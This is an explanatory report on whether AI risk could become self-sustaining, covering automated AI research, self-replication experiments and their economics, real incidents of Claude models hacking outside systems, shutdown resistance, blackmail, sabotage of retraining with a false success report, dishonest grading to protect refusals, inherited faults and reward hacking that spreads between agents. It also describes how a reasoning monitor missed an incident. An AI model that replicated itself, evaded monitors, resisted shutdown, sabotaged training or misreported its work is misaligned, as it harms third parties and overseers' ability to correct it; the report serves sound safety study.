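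Epoch AI set a harder test in October 2026, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of AI chip time and asked them to invent a new training method without internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

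On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement. Its method also made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for this. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Sol left the repeats out of its write-up. Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training but also failed to match its result fully, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too, at least in this case.

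In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used unpublished research instead. They took the central questions of two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. Researchers from the original teams then graded the results. One agent's paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other's scored 1, both clear rejections.

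The agents completed nearly all the engineering without help, debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. They failed mainly at deciding what to do. One planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five, and both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. Each left more than half its model budget unspent.

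The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in almost all the same ways, so the choice of model is less likely to explain the failures. But companies have since released stronger models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

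These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. The company argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is good at this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier development needs open-ended research. If little of it does, the loop could speed up long before an agent can write a good conference paper.

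Training AI to do research also requires a way to score research. One critic argued that defining a good measure is most of the work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research has many measures a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and that a better learning method usually helps with many tasks at once. That seems right for much of the training process, but Kirgis and colleagues could not establish that AI can judge research as a whole. Their agents' own reviews rejected every draft, and since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well.

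### Limits on computing power

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. If hardware is fixed and research speed is proportional to researchers' output to the power 0.55, as in Kwa's calculation, doubling the capability of AI researchers makes research only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so the loop accelerates only if r is above about 1.8.

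This changes the earlier results a lot. At r = 2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, instead of 0.71 times, and the series adds up to about 29 years instead of 41 months. At r = 1.2, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Someone who expects an explosion can reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If each experiment needs half as much, the same hardware can run twice as many, and the original formula applies again. This reply holds only to the extent that small experiments show how large models will behave.

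Computing power is also growing, and Kwa estimates that it triples each year. By the same formula, that would make research about 1.6 times faster each year even if researchers' output did not change. The growth in computing power depends on investors, chip factories and power stations, so for now it comes from outside the loop.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has given some support to both sides of this argument. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Better methods can evidently achieve a lot without ever-larger training runs. Yet Kaplan also thinks computing power may be the most important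 resource for AI research. Finding a better method can take many experiments, even if the model that uses it takes little computing power to train.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion on broader grounds in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field matures. Maintaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips has recently taken about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall at the slowest step, and physical resources are finite. Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in computer chess. Thorstad concludes that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth needs far stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

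The r model already allows for ideas getting harder to find, since each doubling needs more research than the last. Chips kept improving for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers. In the loop, better AI supplies the extra research, but it supplies enough only if r is above 1. Thorstad's chip example shows how much extra research a mature field can require, but it doesn't settle whether AI could supply enough.

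Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase in task length, but a test scored out of 100 could not show a gain close to that size. Neither scale measures how fast an AI does research, which is the quantity used in the r model.

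Thorstad's argument about how long the growth must last is stronger. If r stayed above 1 for three doublings and then fell sharply, AI would become only eight times as capable. The kind of explosion Good imagined probably needs r to stay above 1 for much longer, and nobody has evidence yet about whether it would.

### The November 2026 debate

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also doubts that the evidence is strong enough. He spoke with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026). Erdil said they disagreed mainly over a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps making better use of a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data. These improvements would have to continue through many orders of magnitude before tapering off,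 and might fit ten years of progress into six months.

Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20 percent and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo put it at over 50 percent and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would automate the whole research process in 2027.

The evidence from 2026 supports Erdil's doubts more than it supports confidence in an imminent explosion. The measured speed-ups are large, but they come mainly from well-specified tasks at one company that was also adding hardware, and AI did badly in tests of whole projects. Even so, 10 to 20 percent is a high probability for an event this disruptive. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a plan for it whichever of their estimates is right.

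### Why faster improvement is not itself a harm

An AI system does no harm merely by designing a better successor. The same loop could produce better medicines or better ways to control AI, and Good's machine was useful as long as it was docile. The loop can also pass the first of the three tests, by sustaining itself, but fail the third, because people can decline to train the next model if they control the computers. Smith doubts that debates about AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion at all.

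Rapid improvement in AI increases the damage a fault can do, even if the fault becomes no more common. For example, a weak AI agent that occasionally breaks into other companies' computers to finish a task is a nuisance, but a much more capable agent with the same fault might get into a power grid. A model might also pass a fault on to its successors. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less understood in this way.

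Rapid improvement also leaves developers less time to fix faults. Suppose they need six months to find and correct one. In the worked case with r = 2, capability rises by about 37 percent during the first six months. If the fault appears after the fourth doubling instead, capability grows almost sixfold in the six months they need, and the company may have replaced the faulty system more than once before the correction is ready. With r = 0.7, capability grows by only about 13 percent in the six months after the fourth doubling.

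AI can help with the repairs too, although people may not keep up with it. In the first weeks of a project to secure important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the main delay in defending software then shifted from finding vulnerabilities to patching them.

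## AI systems that copy and sustain themselves

Self-replication occurs when an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other machines. If those machines belonged to other people, the company running the original could no longer stop its AI's research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts copying as self-replication only if the copy is complete and functional and the system makes it without human supervision.

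### What the copies would need

To sustain itself, a population of AI copies would need model files, computing power, a way to pay for that power, and a way to survive attempts to remove the copies.

The most important files for copying a model are its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret, so one of those models would have to steal its own weights before it could copy itself.

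Capable models usually need specialised chips. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) copied one open-weight model that runs on two such chips, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Two smaller models ran on a single chip at $1 to $2 an hour.

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay written at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, treats income as one of the main variables. Suppose a chip rents for $1 an hour and a copy of the model running on it earns $1.30 an hour. Over a 730-hour month, the copy earns $219 more than its rent. If a new copy needs a month's rent in advance, this surplus pays for 0.3 new copies a month. A copy that earns 90 cents an hour runs out of money and stops. A copy on a hacked computer pays no rent, but it loses the machine when the owner notices.

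### Growth and removal

A simple equation describes how the number of copies, N, changes over time:

dN/dt = (b − d)N

Here b is the number of new copies each copy makes per month, and d is the number of removals per copy per month. If both rates stay constant, the population after t months is its starting size multiplied by e^((b − d)t). On average, a copy survives 1/d months and makes b/d new copies in that time, so the reproduction ratio R is b/d.

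The table shows what happens to 1,000 copies when b is 0.3.

| Removal rate d | Average life of a copy | R | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 months | 0.6 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 months | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 5 months | 1.5 | 3,320 |
| 0.1 | 10 months | 3 | 11,023 |

The rows differ only in the defenders, and that difference determines whether the population almost disappears or grows elevenfold. In this model, raising d by 0.1 has the same effect as lowering b by 0.1.

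As in an epidemic, chance helps decide whether the first few copies establish a lasting population. At R = 1.5, meaning each copy produces an average of 1.5 new ones, a population that starts with one copy dies out two-thirds of the time, but one that starts with ten dies out only about 2 percent of the time.

The population would also eventually stop growing, because computers and ways to earn money are limited. The Paris essay predicts such a plateau but compares the result to an endemic virus. A plateau offers limited comfort because the population can recover from large losses. Suppose that, in the model, b falls in a straight line from 0.3 to zero as the population approaches 30,000. With d at 0.2, the population settles at 10,000 copies. If defenders then remove half of them in one operation, b rises to 0.25 for the remaining 5,000, and the population grows back. To eliminate it, defenders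 have to keep d above 0.3.

### Tests of separate steps

Nearly all the published tests concern b. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made live, separate copies of themselves, one in 50 percent of trials and the other in 90 percent. They concluded that AI had crossed a red line and warned of an uncontrolled population of AIs. Critics disputed how much the result proved. The models had copied their files, started the copies and worked around errors, but they already had the files and a machine to put them on. They did not have to earn money, break into anything or avoid removal.

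The Fudan group later tested 32 models. According to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), 11 of them copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". One model succeeded in 70 percent of attempts, again with direct access to the target machine.

In 2024, METR analysed the wider danger, which it called rogue replication. According to Air and colleagues, the analysis treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. It considered a possible danger and did not measure a success rate. In METR's earlier tests, GPT-4 with basic supporting software could do a few of about a dozen relevant tasks, though not reliably.

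RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers more of the process. It has 20 groups of tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models were good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

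RepliBench scores each step separately. If replication took four steps and a system had a 60 percent chance of completing each, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. The tasks are also simplified. The Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence undetected.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". They relied on two studies, the later Fudan work and RepliBench, whose findings conflicted. Neither showed an AI replicating for long against realistic obstacles. The rating was fair given the evidence on models released up to mid-2025, but newer tests have since combined the steps of replication.

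### Tests of the whole sequence

In a study at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, Air and colleagues gave an AI agent a single instruction to break into another computer and install a working copy of a model there. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered a test query.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but left a working copy in only two, or 6 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, left a working copy in 29 of its 36 runs, or 81 percent. Breaking into these targets was already easy, and most of the improvement came from moving the model and starting it. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82.

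The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed copies of Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The test therefore did not cover whether a model with private weights could steal them, which it would have to do before copying itself. Open-weight models did copy themselves, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded 33 percent of the time.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on one machine and did not intervene again until they ended the run. The model broke into a second machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to a fourth. The four machines were on three continents, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the demonstration.

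To calculate a reproduction ratio (R) from a success rate, we also need to know how many attempts each copy makes before someone removes it. On average, a copy needs about 17 attempts to produce one new copy at a 6 percent success rate, and between one and two at 81 percent. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the security firm Mandiant put the median time for companies to detect an intrusion at ten days. In ten days a copy could make 240 attempts of an hour each, so even a 6 percent success rate would give an R of about 14 if there were always another suitable target.

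An AI trying to copy itself would not always find a suitable server. The targets in the experiment each had a deliberate weakness and no defences, and they stored login details where a real website rarely would. The instructions named the target, which also needed the right chips. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable, poorly protected servers is probably the main obstacle to replication on the real internet, but they did not test this.

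Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes another test in which researchers helped the agent in a different way. They gave it ready-made tools for copying itself, the step on which Claude Opus 4 had usually failed. The agent found weaknesses about 80 percent of the time, exploited 53 percent of those it found, and then replicated in 88 percent of cases, for an overall success rate of about 37 percent.

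### Small models on household devices

A model that could run on cheap devices would not need to find servers with specialised chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied this possibility for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, using devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

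Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that they might be able to replicate in practice soon after.

They expect such a population to double over a period of days. If it doubled every five days, it would grow 64-fold in a month, unless it ran short of suitable devices. It would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off, and few owners check what software their appliances are running. But a model small enough for a television box can do much less than a frontier model. A large population of such models could be a serious nuisance, as existing networks of hacked devices are,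 without being able to outwit the people trying to remove it.

### Whether a system would copy itself unasked

Most of these tests measured whether a system could replicate when told to. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. But Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half the models tried to replicate while managing a cluster of computers under operational strain. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a harsher test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down running services to free up resources. In both cases the agent already has access to the machines it might copy itself to.

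An agent could seek more computers without valuing its own survival. The podcaster Wiblin points out that developers train models to work on problems very aggressively, by whatever means they can find, and extra computing power often helps with that.

A person could also release a self-replicating agent on purpose. Criminals and governments already use malware that spreads itself, and every open-weight model that replicated in the Palisade study is free to download. A self-perpetuating process could therefore begin with an AI doing what its user wanted.

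### Four incidents on the real internet

Some of the evidence about what models do outside a laboratory comes from accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described how Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during security exercises. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident.

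In each exercise, Claude had to find secret information on a fictional company's computer. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated the exercise as permitting an attack, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An internal research model entered other organisations' accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. Its stopping may have been chance, because the model usually continued when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points.

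Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public library that supplies most software written in Python. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

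Anthropic initially attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. It now thinks they also involved misalignment, in that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

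These are strong examples of AI systems exceeding the limits people meant to set, but none involved self-replication. The package that reached 15 systems was not a copy of Mythos 5. Each run involved a single instance of Claude, and Anthropic found no coordination, no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. Mythos 5 did try one step that replication would require. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment accounts to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When the attempt to pay failed, it found a free email service.

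The incidents also provide rare evidence about d. Anthropic discovered the January incident involving Opus 4.6 only in August, after its first search had missed it. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen would have done so reliably. But one that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, even though the model was not known to be trying to hide anything.

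### Whether defenders could remove the copies

Many security specialists would expect defenders to win. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the Palisade test environments to "soft jelly" and expects the results would look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Defenders could look for signs of the copies such as very large file transfers, unusual activity on expensive chips and network scans. Most owners of such chips would presumably notice someone else using them, and a cloud provider can close a suspicious account.

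Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, argues that the world is quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The experiment gives this some support. The agents moved files in several ways and set up each copy differently, so defenders could not rely on a single pattern to detect them. Much of the activity also resembled ordinary AI work.

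The Paris essay goes further and calls a population that could fully adapt "unkillable". Someone could download the model again, or a copy could lie dormant and restart later. That makes it hard to eliminate every copy, but a surviving copy leads to a new outbreak only if b exceeds d when it restarts. The essay concedes that early versions might be easy to stop. Its stronger argument is that copies that hide well survive to make more copies, so natural selection could make the population harder to remove without any planning, as happened with mosquitoes under DDT. Selection requires copies to differ in ways they pass on. Exact copies of a model don't differ, but the agents could change their instructions or retrain themselves.

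For now, defenders have the advantage against frontier models, which need secret weights and scarce chips to run. Small open-weight models are easier to hide but less dangerous. This protection depends on capable models needing more computing power than cheap devices have, and Zhou and Freeman's results suggest that this gap is shrinking.

The growth equation shows how early success could mislead defenders. Suppose 1,000 copies start with b at 0.3 and d at 0.5, but the copies get better at hiding and d falls by 10 percent a month. After five months only about 640 copies remain, but d has dropped just below 0.3 and the population starts to grow. It reaches about 1,200 after a year and 17,000 after two. If defenders instead learned faster than the copies and d rose by 10 percent a month, fewer than one copy would remain on average after a year.

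## Faults that survive correction

Deleting copies of a harmful AI system does not repair the fault in the model. Developers can try to correct it with clearer instructions, further training or a replacement model. A fault could survive these attempts in two ways. The system might resist, for example by hiding the fault or disabling its off switch, which would weaken people's ability to stop a harmful process. Or the fault might pass to other systems, which would help the process sustain itself because correcting one system would no longer get rid of the fault.

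### Why an AI system might resist

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, including staying in operation and keeping their goals unchanged. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012.

Suppose an agent's only goal is to plant trees. It will plant 100 if it finishes the job and 50 if someone switches it off halfway, and the chance of being switched off is 80 percent. By disabling the switch, the agent can cut that chance to 10 percent. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to plant 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 trees. If it disables the switch, it can expect to plant 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. The agent doesn't need to fear death to prefer 95, and an agent that makes steel or proves theorems would have a similar reason to resist being switched off.

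The argument also applies to changing an agent's goal. If developers retrained a tree-planting agent to plant hedges, it would stop planting trees. An agent that judges this change by its current goal therefore has a reason to prevent it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this shows only that avoiding shutdown would help with one goal, and an agent may have others, such as respecting people's wishes. If obeying people matters to the agent as much as 50 trees, disabling the switch is worth only 95 − 50 = 45 trees, and the agent leaves it alone. If obedience is worth 20 trees, disabling the switch is worth 75, and the agent does it. Whether the agent disables the switch therefore depends on these weights, which the argument does not specify.

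A request to shut down also carries information. Suppose the agent takes it as a sign that carrying on has a 60 percent chance of destroying every tree, including those already planted. Carrying on is then worth 40 trees on average and stopping is worth 50, so the agent prefers to stop. Thorstad thinks this matters most when the stakes are existential, because a catastrophe for humanity would ruin many of the goals an agent might have.

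Two mathematical results are meant to support the argument. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens if it stays on will reliably stop people from pressing the off switch. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the switch. Thorstad replies that an agent that minds disobeying people would not satisfy this assumption. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, and showed that in some new situations most of those goals favour staying on. But models learn general lessons from training, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because its training never mentioned one.

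These objections undermine the claim that any capable agent will resist correction, but they are less reassuring about agents that are already misaligned. A common form of misalignment is giving too little weight to people's wishes, and the tree-planting agent disables its switch when it does this. Developers could therefore meet the most resistance from the systems that most need correcting.

Training might remove an agent's motive to keep running. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins in a grid game without preferring longer games to shorter ones. The agents learned this almost perfectly, but they also passed up chances to extend the game and collect more coins. An agent with no preference for running longer may therefore be less useful, which would give companies a reason not to build one.

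### Experiments on shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

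An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate of shutdown resistance to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2 percent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives a simpler explanation, that the models did not know which instruction mattered more. In 1,000 runs of a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately asked for the next problem, and so accepted shutdown, only 7 percent of the time. The rate rose to 84 percent when the researchers told it in advance to comply with any shutdown message. It reached 100 percent when they made clear that shutdown came before the maths and explained how to comply, and it stayed there even when they added that a newer model would replace Gemini. With the same clear instructions,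 o3 and o4-mini never resisted. All three models complied every time if the shutdown request came after they had finished their work.

Palisade's researchers agree that the models resisted largely in order to finish the task. A reader who commented on the Google DeepMind post argued that this supports Omohundro and Bostrom, because the agent they imagine also avoids shutdown only to finish its work. Both readings fit the results. The models seem to have resisted for roughly the reason Omohundro and Bostrom give, but a clear instruction stopped nearly all of them. This fault therefore does not survive correction, although someone has to foresee that the instruction will be needed.

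### Blackmail, sabotage and false labels

In another experiment from 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Models from every major developer in the study showed at least some willingness to do harm in such scenarios, according to the original report, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces in part. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test.

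Critics called such scenarios contrived, and that criticism still partly applies to the follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The researchers deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the details until some model misbehaved, so the rates do not measure how often models would misbehave in ordinary use. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes all these results harder to interpret.

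In one of the new scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro works on a fictional project to retrain a model. It has objected that the training will remove the model's ability to say that it withdraws its consent, but the project lead overrules it. In one run, Gemini replaced a file that the training depended on with one full of zeros, so the training left the targeted traits in place. It then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

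Gemini interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 secretly kept an unauthorised backup in one run. The other ten models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, but many of them blocked or changed the training without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did so in 13 of 20 runs. Open interference is still disobedience, but it leaves people able to correct the problem.

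Lynch and colleagues also tested whether models would grade other models dishonestly. They collected 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as helping to run a political surveillance system. They then asked other models whether it had followed the order, and the right answer was always no. When the researchers told the graders that developers would use "no" answers to train future models not to refuse in this way, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86 percent of the time. When they told the graders that developers would use "yes" answers for this training instead, it was wrong 17 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74 percent to 3 percent.

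The records had not changed, so the models must have been responding to the effects their answers would have. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave wrong answers 1 to 14 percent of the time, but the refusals all involved values that Claude models tend to defend. A stricter definition of following an order cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 7 percent, mostly because it declined to give either answer.

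The same behaviour that protects a model's refusal to spy on dissidents, which many people would sympathise with, could equally protect a harmful trait, and it would corrupt the measurements that developers use to find such traits. Models may also protect one another. Fortune (2026) reported on research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models, more often when they had information that other models were present. If that carried over to real work, developers could not safely rely on one AI system to report faults in another.

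### Traits that pass through training data

Developers often train models on text that other models have written, so a fault in one model can reach another without anyone copying its code or weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model's traits can pass to another model through data that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. A model instructed to be obsessed with cats continued number sequences, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too. Filtering the data for mentions of cats would not have prevented this, because the data contained only numbers.

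It is unclear how general subliminal learning is. Researchers have found it in versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a few small open-weight models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a way of adapting a model that saves compute by training only a small number of added weights. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's weights have less to worry about.

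A little bad data can also have broad effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) builds on the discovery that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) showed that data can cause misalignment even after passing a safety screen. Claude wrote the data on the researchers' instructions and needed many attempts, and the model it misaligned was small. The result shows that screening can fail against a determined author, but not that harmful data often gets through by accident.

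*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the data, the model and the training method. *Position* (2026), a paper asking for stronger evidence in this field, describes a model trained on harmless preferences about art and style. The usual test classed 5.9 percent of its coherent answers as misaligned, compared with 4 percent in an earlier study that used deliberately malicious code. Either harmless data can misalign a model or the test raises false alarms, and both possibilities make the published rates harder to trust.

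An inherited fault lasts longer if it is hard to detect, and it can spread if each faulty model helps to train several others. Suppose each faulty model's output helps to train one successor, the fault passes on 90 percent of the time, and developers find and remove it in half of those cases. The fault then has a 45 percent chance of surviving each generation and about a 2 percent chance of surviving five. If developers remove it only a tenth of the time because it is well hidden, its chance of surviving five generations rises to 35 percent. In both cases it will probably disappear eventually. But if each faulty model's output helps to train three successors, even the easier fault to detect is passed on to an average of 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 of them, so the number of faulty models tends to grow. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values.

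### Cheating that spreads between agents

Faults can also spread while agents work together, without any training. The most detailed evidence concerns reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that just returned the answer the test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

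Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of their submissions, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, and only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

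Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment with three OpenAI models varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
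| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test in every one.

Agents still copied cheats that had been caught. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 96 percent of agents copied it. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68 percent still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code and the verdict also cheated. Vaid suggests that a cheat gives other agents a method as well as permission. Every honest solution failed, so even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass the test.

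Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent posted one in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if nobody had yet labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent if the record already showed that label. A second warning reduced cheating further. In a setting with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

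The habit of cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation. When agents got a second problem and an empty record, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39 percent. Most of the fault therefore disappeared with the conversation, and the model's weights never changed.

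The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in every network. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12 percent. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

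### Why these figures are not a reproduction ratio

R is the average number of further cheats that one cheat causes. In the experiment, 94 percent of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, but about 4 percent would have cheated anyway, so exposure accounts for roughly 90 percentage points. R also depends on how many agents see each cheat, which the experiment does not establish. If one other agent sees each cheat, R is about 0.9 and the cheating dies out. If three do, the cheating spreads, with R at about 2.7 at least until their contacts overlap.

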